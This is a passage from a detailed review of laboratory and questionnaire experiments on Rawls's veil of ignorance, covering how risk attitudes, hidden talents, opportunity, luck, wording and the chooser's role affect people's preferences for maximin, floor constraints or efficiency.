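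This does not imply that most people have similar preferences. *Linking Social and Personal Preferences* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian business school NHH, reports substantial differences among participants in both their preferences and their patterns of choice. The theory links one person's choices to each other and leaves open whether cautious people tend to be more or less generous than bold ones.

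### Gambles for oneself and allocations to others

Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues (2016) examined whether people's attitudes to risk are related to their attitudes to inequality. Their participants chose gambles for themselves and also divided money among anonymous others, as spectators unaffected by the result. According to *From risk to fairness*, a commentary on the experiments by Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016), most participants used similar strategies in both tasks. Those who favoured the highest minimum for others tended to avoid gambles with the lowest possible payoffs, and those who favoured the largest total for others tended to choose the gambles with the highest expected payoff.

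Kameda and colleagues also tracked attention and found that participants looked most at the worst outcome in both tasks, whether or not they went on to choose by the maximin rule. Those who maximised the total had therefore noticed the worst-off position and decided that the gain elsewhere was worth more. This gives Rawls some support on the psychological point that people naturally start from the worst position, but it does not show that they would agree to his rule.

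People might also favour the distribution with the highest minimum because they dislike wide gaps, since that distribution usually has the smallest spread too. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* separated these two concerns in a later experiment with spectators. Participants rejected the distribution with the largest total in 73 per cent of cases. A model that combined concern for the minimum with concern for the total explained their choices better than one based on the average and the variance. The researchers also tracked participants' computer mouse movements as they decided, and found that differences in the minimum affected the mouse's path more strongly than differences in the variance. In these choices, an apparent dislike of inequality is more often a wish to help whoever gets least.

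Although choices in the two tasks were related, Kameda's participants followed the maximin rule significantly more often when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves. Kappes and colleagues, like Cooper and colleagues, suggest that people are unsure how others would experience a bad outcome and so guard against it. They compare this with an experiment in which most people were more reluctant to give painful electric shocks to a stranger for money than to themselves.

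Ogawa, Ueshima and colleagues (2018), in *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, found that people were closer to risk-neutral when choosing a gamble for someone else than when choosing for themselves. This is evidence against the explanation that uncertainty about other people's feelings makes choosers careful, since they should have been careful here too. The extra concern for the minimum probably comes from having several people whose payoffs will differ, because a larger total can then leave a particular person worse off, which cannot happen in a gamble for one stranger.

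The menus limit what one can conclude about maximin. Kappes and colleagues point out that the rules led to fairly similar outcomes in Kameda's experiments, so choosing the highest minimum reduced the group's total only a little. They doubt that as many people would choose it if it barely helped the worst-off and greatly reduced the total. They also doubt that people who favour the total would accept a terrible outcome for one person. They think many people may be prioritarians, who maximise a sum that gives more weight to benefits for those who are worse off. Faced with the prices in the table above, such people would give the poor position a smaller share as the price of equality rises, as most of the Xiamen students did.

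### What the brain studies add

Kameda and colleagues also scanned participants' brains during both tasks. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, an area researchers associate with taking another person's perspective, was related to how much the worst outcome mattered in both kinds of choice. Its connection to the caudate, a region involved in valuing options, was stronger when participants chose for others. One interpretation is that people weighing a gamble imagine their unlucky selves much as they imagine the poorest recipient.

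Kappes and colleagues warn that the scans cannot show whether the same neurons serve both functions. The area may respond to any comparison that requires imagining an alternative, not just to comparisons about fairness.

Brain stimulation can show whether changing activity in an area changes people's choices. In *Whether Modulating the Activity of the Temporalparietal Junction Alters Distribution Decisions*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2017) applied a weak current to both sides of the head in 52 students and gave another 26 a sham treatment. Students who received the current gave more equal shares when they knew they would be in the richest position. But the current had this effect whichever way it ran, although one direction should excite the right side and the other should inhibit it. The experiment suggests that the temporoparietal junction plays some role when people decide how much of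 their own advantage to give up, but it is not evidence that the area produces the maximin choice behind a veil.

### Do the findings conflict?

Kameda and colleagues found that people who chose more cautiously in one task showed more concern for the worst-off in another. Heufer and colleagues found that how cautiously people chose in the lottery was unrelated to how much they changed their choice behind the veil. Both findings can hold, because the first study compared people's choices in two tasks, while the second compared their choices in one task with how much their choices changed.

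Suppose four students give 10, 10, 40 and 40 to the lottery's bad outcome, and 5, 15, 35 and 45 to the poor position behind the veil. The correlation between their lottery and veil choices is about 0.95, so one could fairly say that caution and concern for the poor position go together. Yet one cautious student gave 5 more behind the veil than in the lottery and the other gave 5 less, and the same is true of the two bold students, so caution does not predict the direction of the change. Both research teams' findings would therefore hold for these four students.

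A spectator's allocation also differs from a veil choice because spectators have no payoff of their own, so caution for themselves cannot directly explain what they choose. They might decide by imagining themselves as each recipient in turn and asking which distribution they would want to be placed in at random. A spectator who does this will apply their own taste for risk, so their allocations will match their gambles. Behind a real veil, the same person would choose as they do in the lottery, like the 51 students in Xiamen whose choices did not clearly differ between the two.

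In *Distributive justice and risky decisions*, Kodani, Saito and colleagues (2021) added a veil task to the design used by Kameda and colleagues, and their results provide some support for this explanation. They again found that people who favoured the maximin distribution as spectators preferred the maximin gamble for themselves. The strength of this relationship depended on what people chose behind the veil, where they had to consider their own risk and other people's payoffs at once. A simpler possible explanation is that people save effort by scanning each menu for the smallest number and avoiding it, which would produce similar choices in all three tasks without any thought about fairness.

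If cautious people also cared more about the poor for reasons unrelated to their caution, the students in Xiamen who moved towards equality behind the veil should have been more cautious in the lottery. The researchers detected no such difference. Kameda's correlation therefore probably reflects a shared way of judging payoffs more than an additional dislike of inequality among cautious people, though this is only an inference, because the two studies used different tasks and menus. A proper test would have the same people gamble, divide money as spectators, and choose both in front of the veil and behind it, repeating each task often enough to show how much their choices vary by chance.

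Lottery choices predict a group's average choice behind the veil better than they predict each individual's. In Xiamen, the lottery task predicted the average veil choice almost exactly, but more than a quarter of the students chose differently in the two tasks, even after a generous allowance for error. If the theory that Zame and colleagues tested is right, predicting those students' veil choices also requires knowing how they would divide the money when they already know which share is theirs.

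## What the laboratory veil hides and what it leaves visible

A defender of Rawls's theory can accept all these results and still deny that they count against it, because the experiments leave out most of the original position, the situation in which the parties in *A Theory of Justice* choose. Participants usually know or can roughly guess the odds, know their own abilities and tastes, and divide small sums of money instead of choosing principles for a whole society.

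Rawls also ranked his principles. Equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and the right to vote, come first. Fair equality of opportunity comes second. It requires that people with the same talents and willingness to use them have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The difference principle comes last. The ranking is lexical, meaning that a lower principle counts only once the higher ones are satisfied, so no gain in income can make up for a loss of liberty. The difference principle applies to primary goods, which Rawls thought useful whatever a person wants from life. These include opportunities and powers as well as income and wealth.

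The philosopher Norman Daniels, in a 2003 essay that Teng and colleagues quote, restated Rawls's argument that maximin suits the parties because they face deep uncertainty and because "the stakes are so high, namely our lifetime prospects". A coin flip for a few euros has neither feature. This difference matters only if it changes what people choose, and experimenters have tried adding some of the missing features.

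### Unknown odds

A veil is thin if people know the probability of ending up in each position, and thick if they do not. Harsanyi described a thin veil and Rawls a thick one. The experiments in Mannheim, Alicante and Xiamen all used a thin veil, with participants equally likely to end up in either of two positions.

Leong (2014), in *The Prince and the Pauper*, set out to compare the two with an unpaid questionnaire, which 195 people answered in seven groups. Respondents imagined being one of two identical twins separated at birth. Twin A grew up in a rich neighbourhood, went to a good school and has a well-paid job. Twin B grew up poor, dropped out of school and struggles to make ends meet. The twins then get the chance to change places. When respondents did not know which twin they were and were given no odds, 60 per cent called the exchange fair. The share was 16 per cent when they were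 certain to be the rich twin and 72 per cent when they were certain to be the poor one.

These answers show how strongly people's own position affects what they call fair, but little about choice behind a thick veil. The exchange still leaves one rich twin and one poor twin, so respondents were not choosing between distributions. Leong did ask them to divide A's $1 million between the twins, but only at stated odds. The table gives the percentage who chose each division.

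| A's share / B's share | 20% chance of being A | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 / $500,000 | 65 | 34 | 24 |
| $1 million / $0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| $800,000 / $200,000 | 24 | 22 | 55 |
| $200,000 / $800,000 | 8 | 40 | 15 |

Someone with a 20 per cent chance of being rich has worse prospects than someone with an 80 per cent chance, but knows exactly as much. Leong nonetheless describes the veil as very thick at 20 per cent and very thin at 80 per cent.

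The answers are also hard to explain. With a 20 per cent chance of being A, the last division gives a respondent an 80 per cent chance of $800,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $200,000. With an 80 per cent chance of being A, the third division gives the same gamble. Yet 8 per cent took this gamble in the first case and 55 per cent in the second, so people were not considering only their own prospects. Respect for A's existing wealth cannot fully explain the answers either, because at even odds 40 per cent gave B the larger share.

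Leong's study therefore leaves open whether unknown odds push people towards maximin. Experiments on private bets suggest that they may not. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and his co-authors offered people bets on drawing a ball of a certain colour, some with known odds and some with unknown odds. For each unknown bet, they found the known probability of winning that people considered equally good. The principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them, predicted the choices best, and did substantially better than a version of maximin. The researchers had expected people to be wary of unknown odds.

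If people reason this way behind a thick veil, they will assume equal odds and choose as they would behind a thin one. Harsanyi thought rational people would do this, and Rawls thought the parties should not. Bets on coloured balls cannot settle which of them was right about a choice that affects a whole life. But an experimenter could easily test how people divide money behind a thick veil by drawing their positions from an urn without telling them what is in it.

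### Knowing one's own abilities

Talents influence people who have a real society in mind, as many of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did. Talents also matter directly if payoffs depend on performance.

To study the effect of hiding talent, Gerber and colleagues assigned it in the laboratory. They ran 32 rounds with 170 people in Hamburg, almost all students, in groups of ten, and paid them for one round chosen at random. In each round, participants had 10 tokens to invest and a productivity of 1.2, 3 or 5, with equal odds. Someone with a productivity of 5 who invested all 10 tokens produced 50. Before investing, participants joined one of three communities. In one, everyone kept what they produced. In another, members shared the total in proportion to what each invested, so that effort counted but talent did not. In the third, they shared it equally.

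When participants chose a community, they knew their productivity, knew only that it was one of two values, or knew only the odds. The table gives the percentage of choices for each community.

| Knowledge of own productivity | Keep own income | Share by investment | Share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67 | 25 | 8 |
| Partial | 48 | 36 | 16 |
| None | 35 | 49 | 16 |

Gerber and colleagues call the last condition a thick veil, although participants knew the odds. Hiding talent clearly increased redistribution, as Rawls would expect, but most of the increase went to the community that shared by investment. Equal sharing never rose above 16 per cent. Its obvious drawback was that members could live off other people's investments, and they did invest less under that rule.

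Surprisingly, 35 per cent still chose to keep their own income when they knew nothing about their productivity. If they invested everything, they would end up with 12, 30 or 50 tokens, about 31 on average. In a large community that shared by investment, they could expect the same average with much less risk. Gerber and colleagues attribute this choice mainly to biased expectations. Participants behaved as if their productivity in the next round depended on their current one, even though it was drawn afresh each round.

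People may also expect to do well because they overrate their abilities, or because they would like to be at the top. Baumann and Liu (2024) registered an online experiment on this, *Overconfidence behind the veil of ignorance*, with a planned sample of 1,200, and ran it in November 2024. In groups of five, luck and relative performance in a quiz determined who became a high earner. They randomly assigned groups to high or low inequality in the first period. Participants judged their chances of reaching the top and chose how unequal incomes would be in the second period. In one version, participants also received feedback about their actual chances.

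In *Dreaming Rich*, Baumann and Liu report that participants who started with high inequality were more confident of reaching the top and later chose more unequal distributions. Accurate feedback did not eliminate either effect. They attribute these effects to the larger rewards at the top, which give people a stronger motive to believe they will get there.

Random assignment makes it likely that the initial inequality caused both changes. It is less certain that confidence was the link between them, because participants may instead have become used to large gaps. *Dreaming Rich* also reports that people in more unequal countries are more optimistic about moving up, even though fewer of them do. By contrast, Moore, Choudhari and Wu studied Americans' beliefs about their own future prosperity and found no evidence that overconfidence reduces support for redistribution.

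Rawls's parties cannot be overconfident about their talents, since they do not know what their talents are. If Baumann and Liu are right about the mechanism, experiments in which ability affects income will underestimate how much people would share behind a fuller veil. Overconfidence about talent would not explain why so few participants choose maximin when a plain lottery determines income, though overconfidence about luck might.

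### Opportunity before income

Most veil experiments let participants choose only between income distributions, so they cannot test the order in which Rawls put his principles. Bruner (2018), in *Decisions behind the veil*, added fair equality of opportunity to the choices and designed the experiment to detect a lexical ranking. Participants widely supported both utilitarianism and fair opportunity but ranked utilitarianism first, whereas Rawls put fair opportunity ahead of maximising the sum of advantages.

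The result is more damaging to Rawls than another finding that few participants chose maximin, because it concerns a principle he ranked above the difference principle. It also answers the complaint that participants never had a chance to show that they cared about opportunity. They did care about it, but pursued it only once the total was as large as possible. But no finite set of choices can establish a strictly lexical ranking. People who gave up no income for fairer opportunities in the experiment might do so if they had to give up less, or if the opportunities mattered more to their lives.

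Teng and colleagues made opportunity matter more by having the division of money determine how well people could do later work. About 200 students at National Taiwan University chose among Hörisch's divisions, scaled up so that the most unequal one gave 240 tokens to one player and nothing to the other, and the equal split gave 80 to each. Students then had two minutes to move on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints, earning 30 tokens for each success. Some could see a number showing the slider's position. In practice rounds, students completed an average of 12.7 sliders with the number and 5.6 without it.

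In the experiment, the number stood in for a primary good. A student could see it only if they received at least 0, 35 or 75 tokens from the division, depending on the version. The next table gives the expected total earnings from the division and the later task for a student with average scores and an equal chance of either position.

| Division | Threshold 0 | Threshold 35 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
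| 240 / 0 | 501 | 395 | 395 |
| 160 / 40 | 481 | 481 | 375 |
| 80 / 80 | 461 | 461 | 461 |

The share of students choosing the equal split was 14 per cent with no threshold, almost the same as in Mannheim, and 54 per cent with a threshold of 75. Teng and colleagues take this as strong support for the difference principle, properly understood. They read Rawls as arguing that losing primary goods is so bad that a rational person will secure them for the worst-off position, even without an extreme fear of risk.

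The table shows a problem with this interpretation. At a threshold of 75, the equal split also gives the highest expected earnings, so a risk-neutral person would choose it under Harsanyi's theory. Of the 33 students who chose it, 22 were maximising their own expected utility, according to the researchers' estimates. A floor constraint of 75 would lead to the same choice. The 54 per cent therefore shows that people protect the worst-off position when doing so also gives the highest expected earnings, which neither side disputes.

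In the 35-token version, a floor of 35 leads to the 160/40 division, which is also best for a risk-neutral student, while maximin still requires the equal split. The share of students choosing 160/40 rose from 11 to 21 per cent, although this could be chance (p = 0.11). After accounting for each student's expected earnings, the researchers found no special attraction to the equal split. As in the group experiments, students seem to have cared more about securing a minimum than about raising the lowest payoff as far as possible.

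In a later experiment with 128 students, Teng and colleagues removed the threshold and let people divide the primary good itself, which was now a margin of error, the distance a slider could be from the midpoint and still count. The most unequal division gave one player a margin of 6 and the other 0, and the equal split gave each a margin of 2. A student could expect to complete about 12.1 sliders under the most unequal division and 11.6 under the equal split, so equality reduced expected output by less than 4 per cent.

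Even so, only 35 per cent chose the equal split, compared with 21 per cent of students who divided money alone, and the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.086, one-tailed). The share also depended heavily on the procedure. It was 14 per cent when the division paid out money as well as margins, and 66 per cent among students who had just made a decision about money alone. Because the share varied so much, these results give little support to the claim that people apply the difference principle to opportunities. At most, students seem somewhat more protective of the means to earn than of earnings.

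### Luck and choice together

Rawls thought it arbitrary that birth and natural ability should decide how people's lives go. Luck egalitarians build on this idea, arguing that society should compensate people for bad luck but leave them with the results of their own choices. In *Chance versus choice*, Bone, Crosetto and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of York to test whether people would choose such a rule before they knew their luck.

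The 239 participants, mostly students, belonged to societies of four. Each member had an even chance of good or bad luck and could either leave early or stay for a dull 20-minute questionnaire. An unlucky person who left had the lowest income, £0, and a lucky person who stayed had the highest, £10. Participants did not learn the other two incomes until they had chosen a rule. Each society also had £40 to share out. Under equal payments, the society used this money to cancel differences in income, so everyone had the same total. Under equal dividends, each member received £10 of it and the differences remained.

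In two simple cases, members differed only in luck, and 59 and 63 per cent of participants chose equal payments. In two others, members differed only in whether they stayed, and 62 per cent chose equal dividends each time. These were the luck-egalitarian choices, but only 46 participants (19 per cent) made all four. If the choices had been independent of one another, with the same overall percentages, about 14 per cent would have done so. Many participants apparently supported parts of luck egalitarianism without holding it as a principle.

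When luck and choice both vary, the luck-egalitarian rule can become impossible to follow in full. Suppose the lucky person who leaves earns £3 and the unlucky person who stays earns £4. The unlucky person must receive £3 more from the fund than the lucky one to equalise the two who leave, and £6 more to equalise the two who stay. If both unlucky people receive the same dividend, the lucky person who stays gets a dividend £3 smaller than the lucky person who leaves, and so loses part of the reward for staying. Only 17 of the 46 kept to the rule in this combined case. When asked which part of it to give up if necessary, 13 of them kept full compensation for luck and gave up some of the reward for effort.

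The York veil hid people's luck and two of the four incomes, but participants still knew how they felt about dull questionnaires. Someone who knew they would leave could gain from equal payments by sharing in what others earned by staying, while someone sure to stay had the opposite interest. Rawls's parties have no such knowledge. Still, self-interest was probably not the main reason for the modest support for the luck-egalitarian pattern. Half the participants chose rules for a society they would not belong to if their choice counted, and 17 per cent of them chose that pattern, slightly below the 22 per cent of members who did.

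The experiment also provides no evidence about maximin, because when members differ only in luck, the worst payoff is the same under either rule. A member receives it by being unlucky in a society where everyone else is unlucky too. Bone and colleagues admit that the task was complex and that some participants probably did not understand it.

### What remains out of reach

Experimenters can add some of the missing features, though it may be difficult or expensive. They can hide the odds, assign talents, and make opportunities depend on the division. They cannot reproduce the choice behind the priority of liberty, because no laboratory can offer participants a society with fewer political rights and more money and then make them live in it. Researchers can ask about such a society in a questionnaire, but an answer that has no consequences for the participant is poor evidence about a principle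 that Rawls thought people would hold to even at great sacrifice. The same limits apply to choosing for one's whole life and for one's descendants.

An experimenter cannot make people forget what they value or how they feel about risk, either. Allard and Cova, in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, also point out that participants arrive knowing their own principles of justice, while Rawls's parties do not know theirs. Many of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students argued from opinions about welfare and work that Rawls's veil would have hidden.

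Rawls's claim about the parties is therefore partly a deduction from how he described them, and students' choices cannot refute that part. But he could not treat evidence about ordinary people as irrelevant. Allard and Cova cite his 1974 paper *The Independence of Moral Theory*, in which he called the construction of moral theory "a kind of psychology" that sets out the moral conceptions people hold or would hold under suitable conditions. He meant judgements that people still hold after reflecting on them and comparing them with rival views, which a single paid choice does not provide.

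The experimenters reply that a partial veil can still answer a limited question. Hörisch acknowledges that her students knew their sex and ability, but argues that the veil was perfect with respect to their positions and payoffs, which were what she wanted to study. Frohlich and Oppenheimer defend their experiments more broadly as an approximation. The Hamburg study gives this defence some support, since hiding more about people's talents moved their choices in the direction Rawls predicted, although most stopped well short of equal sharing.

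One difficulty for this defence is that hiding the odds and raising the stakes both bring an experiment closer to Rawls's conditions, but may affect choices differently. Bruner and Lindauer's *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?* notes that the exact circumstances of choice significantly affect which arrangements participants endorse, and that earlier experiments largely ignored the question of which description of the original position is right. Private bets suggest that hiding the odds alone would change choices little. The Taiwanese results suggest that threatening something essential changes choices a great deal, but mainly by making people insist on a minimum. An experiment that combined unknown odds with a low threshold, like the 35-token one, would test Rawls's prediction more fairly, because maximin and a floor constraint would then lead to different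 choices.

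## Wording, role and the source of income

Researchers can change what people choose without changing the payoffs on the menu, by describing the task differently, giving the chooser another role, or changing how people get their positions. Such a change may affect what people want for themselves or others, what they think someone in a given position deserves, or what they think the experimenter expects of them. In the last case, their choices are poor evidence about fairness.

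### Removing the word "justice"

Early critics of Frohlich and Oppenheimer suspected that the students were trying to please the experimenters. The booklet began with the topic of justice in income distributions and introduced the four rules as notions of justice, so students might have acted more fair-mindedly than they felt. This would matter for a test of Rawls and Harsanyi, whose choosers are assumed to be self-interested.

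Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave six groups at Maryland a booklet that never mentioned justice. It told students that the experiment was about committee decisions on how to distribute income in a society that included them, and that it would explain how each rule would affect what they got. The booklet also called the four options "rules" instead of "principles", but everything else stayed the same.

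Four of the six groups chose a floor constraint and two chose the average-maximising rule. Of the 15 North American groups that made the same decision with the standard booklet, 14 chose a floor constraint, one chose the maximin rule and none chose the average-maximising rule. If the wording made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance that both average-maximising groups were among the six. Students may have paid more attention to the total when nobody mentioned justice, but this pattern rests on two groups and was noticed only after the results were known.

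Removing the references to justice from the booklet barely changed the floors. Four Maryland groups with the standard booklet set an average floor of $12,125, and the four without the references set one of $12,413 (p = 0.723). With so few groups, the true effect of removing them could plausibly range from a decrease of about $1,600 to an increase of about $2,200. Even so, most groups kept a floor, while students who had only been pretending to care about the poor should have dropped it.

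The test removed the word "justice" but kept the social setting. Both booklets asked students to think of the payoffs as yearly family incomes in "a democratic society of moderate scarcity", which sounds much like Rawls's own language. A student who pictured real families could be just as drawn to an income floor, and guess that the experimenters would approve of one, without reading the word. A stricter version would have described only five payoffs and a random draw.

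### Income from an unknown task

The 18 Maryland groups that worked for their incomes chose a rule knowing that their pay would depend on how well they did at a task, but not what the task was. The task was correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. One student said they were fairly confident of earning good money in the outside world, but told the group that, because the skills needed were unknown, "I won't be able to make a penny here".

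These groups were no more reluctant to redistribute than the others, although one would expect them to be if people think that workers deserve what they earn. Twelve groups chose a floor constraint, three combined a floor with a range constraint, and three chose a range constraint alone, so a third of the groups wanted to limit the gap between rich and poor. Only four of the 63 groups that drew their incomes at random chose a range constraint. The average floor in the groups that earned their incomes was $10,750, close to the roughly $11,200 set by the other Maryland groups.

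Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment does not establish that earning an income makes people more egalitarian, because they changed the booklet as well as the source of income. The new booklet began by stating that lifetime income is "in part a result of many genetic and social accidents", and that societies can deal with these inequities through redistribution. Students might reasonably have concluded that the experimenters favoured redistribution. The average-maximising rule now meant no taxes at all, and the maximin rule meant taxing incomes until the lowest reached 80 per cent of the average. The opening text could explain why no group chose the average-maximising rule, and the researchers could not rule this out because they had no version with earned income and a neutral introduction.

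### Luck against a typing test

*In search of unanimously preferred income distributions* (Cetre, Lobeck and colleagues, 2018) reports a French experiment that made a cleaner comparison by changing only how people got their positions. The researchers asked 320 people in groups of five to choose between pairs of projects that paid different bonuses, as if they worked together in a firm. They told 150 participants that a random draw would assign the bonuses, and the other 170 that their rank in a simple task would. As at Maryland, they described the task only after people had chosen behind the veil. Participants then had 30 seconds to type as many meaningless five-letter words as they could.

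The next table gives two of the pairs, in points worth half a euro cent each.

| Position | Pair 1, unequal | Pair 1, more equal | Pair 6, unequal | Pair 6, more equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 300 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

In pair 1 and three others, both projects had the same total payoff. In pair 6 and two others, the unequal project paid some positions more than the other project did, and none less.

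When the totals were equal, 71 per cent of choices in the luck version favoured the more equal project, compared with 57 per cent in the task version, a difference significant at the 1 per cent level. When the unequal project left nobody worse off, at least 95 per cent of participants chose it in every pair, whether luck or the task decided positions. The maximin rule does not distinguish between the projects in these last pairs, since the lowest payoff is 400 either way. Someone who disliked large gaps for their own sake could still have rejected the extra 2,000 points for the top position, but almost nobody did so behind the veil.

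The obvious explanation for the 14-point difference is that people think a gap is fairer when those at the top have earned their place. Another is that people who expect to do well at a task want the top prize to be large. In the task version, 97 per cent of participants predicted that they would come third or better, though only 60 per cent could.

Cetre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence was responsible. They argue that if it were, far more than 46 per cent of these participants would have chosen the unequal project in pair 1. They also found no significant link between predicted rank and choices in three of the four pairs with equal totals. In the remaining pair, people who expected to come third were much more likely than those who expected to come first to choose the more equal project, although it would have given them 100 fewer points at that rank.

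These arguments show that most people were not simply betting that they would win, but optimism could produce the whole difference by swaying only about one person in seven. In the three pairs without a significant link, people who expected to come second or third chose the more equal project about 6 or 7 percentage points more often than people who expected to come first. Optimism would produce this pattern, but chance could too.

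The choices people made once they knew their rank also count against desert. Some participants would receive the same payoff under either project, so they could support whichever they thought fairer at no cost. Cetre and colleagues found that these people chose about as much equality whether luck or the task had decided the positions. A belief that earned inequality is fairer should not disappear when people learn their own rank. Cetre and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2014) and by Bjerk (2016), in which the source of income also made no difference to people who knew their rank.

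Before making any choices for the group, participants played a lottery with the same payoffs as pair 1 for themselves alone. Their choices in it help to show how much caution contributed. The table gives the percentage who chose the more equal project or the equivalent safer lottery.

| Choice | Luck version | Task version |
|---|---|---|
| Private lottery | 64.7 | 59.4 |
| Pair 1 behind the veil | 71.3 | 54.1 |

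People in the luck version chose somewhat more equality for the group than they needed as insurance, and people in the task version chose somewhat less. The two samples differed by about 5 points in the lottery, where the source of income could not have mattered, so the task can account for only about 12 of the 17 points between them in pair 1. The safer lottery had the same average payoff as the riskier one, so anyone even slightly risk-averse should have chosen it, but 38 per cent of participants did not. Prizes ranged from 50 cents to €7, so many people may have enjoyed the gamble, and some may have chosen for the group in the same mood.

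### Judging imagined societies

Questionnaires can vary the link between effort and income much more widely than laboratory experiments can, because nobody has to do the work. But merit is only one thing respondents may weigh. Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues describe such judgements as compromises between equality and efficiency in *Judgments of Social Justice*.

Respondents who describe a good society lose nothing by being generous, and they can easily guess that researchers who ask about justice would like to hear concern for the poor. Their answers may therefore reflect what they think the researchers expect as well as their views on who deserves what.

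Michelbach and colleagues (2003) used hypothetical choices of this kind in *Doing Rawls Justice*. According to Cetre and colleagues, respondents judged nine income distributions that differed in equality, efficiency, need and merit, without having a place in any of them. They seemed to be trying to balance equality and efficiency, and their choices varied a great deal with their social background. This variation is also a reason for caution about the group experiments. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that background did not predict which rule a group chose, but their subjects were students who had talked until they agreed.

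### Scores in a game

Desert and self-interest are hard to separate when people know how well they have done. Curtis (1979), in *Effects of knowledge of self‐interest and social relationship*, had people play a game with another person, then told some that they had the high score and others that they had the low score, and did not tell the rest which score was theirs. Beforehand, she had also led participants to like or dislike the other player. She then tested whether they would share rewards in proportion to the scores, maximise the total, or help whoever was worse off.

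Comparing the three groups can separate self-interest from a belief in rewarding performance. Everyone plays the same game, so learning their own score gives people no new reason to think that the winner deserves a larger reward, and only tells them who would benefit. If people who know their score choose differently from people who do not, self-interest is the natural explanation. Low scorers provide a further check, because a selfish one should want more for the worse-off player, while one who believes in rewarding performance should accept the smaller share.

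The design also makes the choice more personal than in the group experiments. Curtis's participants had just played against someone they had reason to like or dislike, and with only two players, the worse-off person was either themselves or that opponent, whereas Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students were thinking about income classes. People may be more willing to put the lowest payoff first when it belongs to someone they can picture. This would be a change in what they want for others rather than in what they think anyone has earned.

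### Choosing as a spectator

Participants in the standard veil experiment are stakeholders, who will each occupy a position in the distribution chosen. A spectator decides for other people and gets the same payment whatever they choose. Both are impartial, because neither can favour a position they already hold, but only the stakeholder risks a low payoff.

It is not clear in advance whether stakeholders or spectators should choose more equal distributions. An equal distribution is both fairer and safer for a cautious stakeholder, while a spectator has no income at risk and so has no need for the safety. But Hörisch points out that a spectator who picks a very unequal distribution is in effect punishing some people while staying safe. Someone willing to gamble with their own income may not want to do this to others.

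In *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding* (2003), Traub, Seidl and colleagues had participants rank twelve income distributions for a society of five, once as future members of it and once as umpires with no place in it. They tested both roles in a "risk" scenario (usually meaning known odds) and an "ignorance" scenario (usually meaning unknown odds).

In the ignorance scenario, participants were on average less averse to inequality as umpires than as members. About half became less averse when they changed from member to umpire, and about a quarter became more averse. Many participants therefore seem to have valued equality partly as insurance. The quarter who became more averse changed as one would expect of people who are more careful with others' incomes than with their own. (In their survey of earlier experiments, Heufer and colleagues report the opposite average effect, but their account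 of the individual changes agrees with the original study.)

This does not contradict the finding by Kameda and colleagues that people follow the maximin rule more often as spectators than when gambling for themselves. Their study compares choices that affect only the chooser with choices that affect other people. In Traub's comparison, both choices affect other people, and the difference is whether the chooser is also affected.

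Hong and colleagues (2015) studied how spectators choose at different prices of equality. According to Heufer and colleagues, Hong's team put participants in groups of three and had each person divide 20 budgets between a rich and a poor position, at prices from 1 to 10. The team then picked one decision and one member of the group to be the planner. The planner received a fixed payment, and the other two drew the rich and poor positions at random. The spectators' choices were about as consistent as those of people in earlier experiments who divided money between themselves and someone else.

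Hong and colleagues classified about 60 per cent of the participants as preferring efficiency, meaning that they spent a smaller share of the budget on the poor position as the price of equality rose. This is equivalent to a coefficient of constant relative risk aversion below 1. The Xiamen students, who chose as stakeholders behind a veil, had a median coefficient of about 1.2, so more than half of those with estimates were above 1. The difference between the samples fits the idea that people want less equality when they have nothing at stake. But the experiments used different people and different prices, and the Xiamen estimates left out nearly a third of the students.

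The 40 per cent whom Hong and colleagues counted as preferring equality were not necessarily close to the maximin rule. Someone with a coefficient of exactly 1, the threshold for that group, spends half the budget on each position. With a budget of 100 and a price of 10 for the poor position, the rich position gets 50 and the poor one gets 5. At that price, someone with a coefficient slightly above 1 would count as preferring equality while giving the poor position little more than a tenth of what the rich one gets.

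These spectators knew only that a random draw had made the recipients rich or poor. Their choices therefore cannot show what they thought people deserved, and choices most likely differed between the roles because people want different things when their own money is at risk.

### Spectators and earned income

In *When merit breeds luck (or not)*, Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian (2023) combined role, luck and ability in an experiment in Venice. The 180 participants played 12 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. One randomly chosen member of each group was the spectator, with a fixed income of 75 points. The other two answered five questions from university admission tests, and the better scorer received 100 points and the other 50. A random shock then moved 20 or 40 points from one to the other.

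All three voted on a tax rate between 0 and 100 per cent, and the middle vote set the rate. The total was the same at every rate, and a rate of 100 per cent gave everyone 75 points. In one version the two stakeholders knew who had scored higher, and in the other they did not. In both versions, everyone knew the size and direction of the shock.

The table shows the average rate spectators voted for. The third column gives the rate that would come closest to undoing the effect of luck and restoring the incomes the test produced.

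| Incomes after the shock (better scorer / other) | Gap | Rate that undoes luck | Spectators' vote, stakeholders know scores | Spectators' vote, stakeholders behind veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 70 | 10 | 0% | 55% | 48% |
| 120 / 30 | 90 | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| 140 / 10 | 130 | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| 60 / 90 | 30 | 100% | 61% | 72% |

In the first three rows, spectators voted on average for more redistribution than undoing luck would require. They were therefore willing to take some of what the better scorer had earned, but they did not go as far as full equality even when it was free. Some may always have voted for 100 per cent and others for very little.

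The last row, where luck reversed the order of the two incomes, is the best evidence that spectators cared about desert. When the stakeholders were behind the veil, spectators voted for a higher rate in this row than in the second, although the income gap was only a third as large, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.08). When the stakeholders knew their scores, the reversal made no clear difference. Bernasconi and colleagues also compared the two versions row by row and found a significant difference only in the last row (p = 0.033). With four comparisons, one result at that level could be chance.

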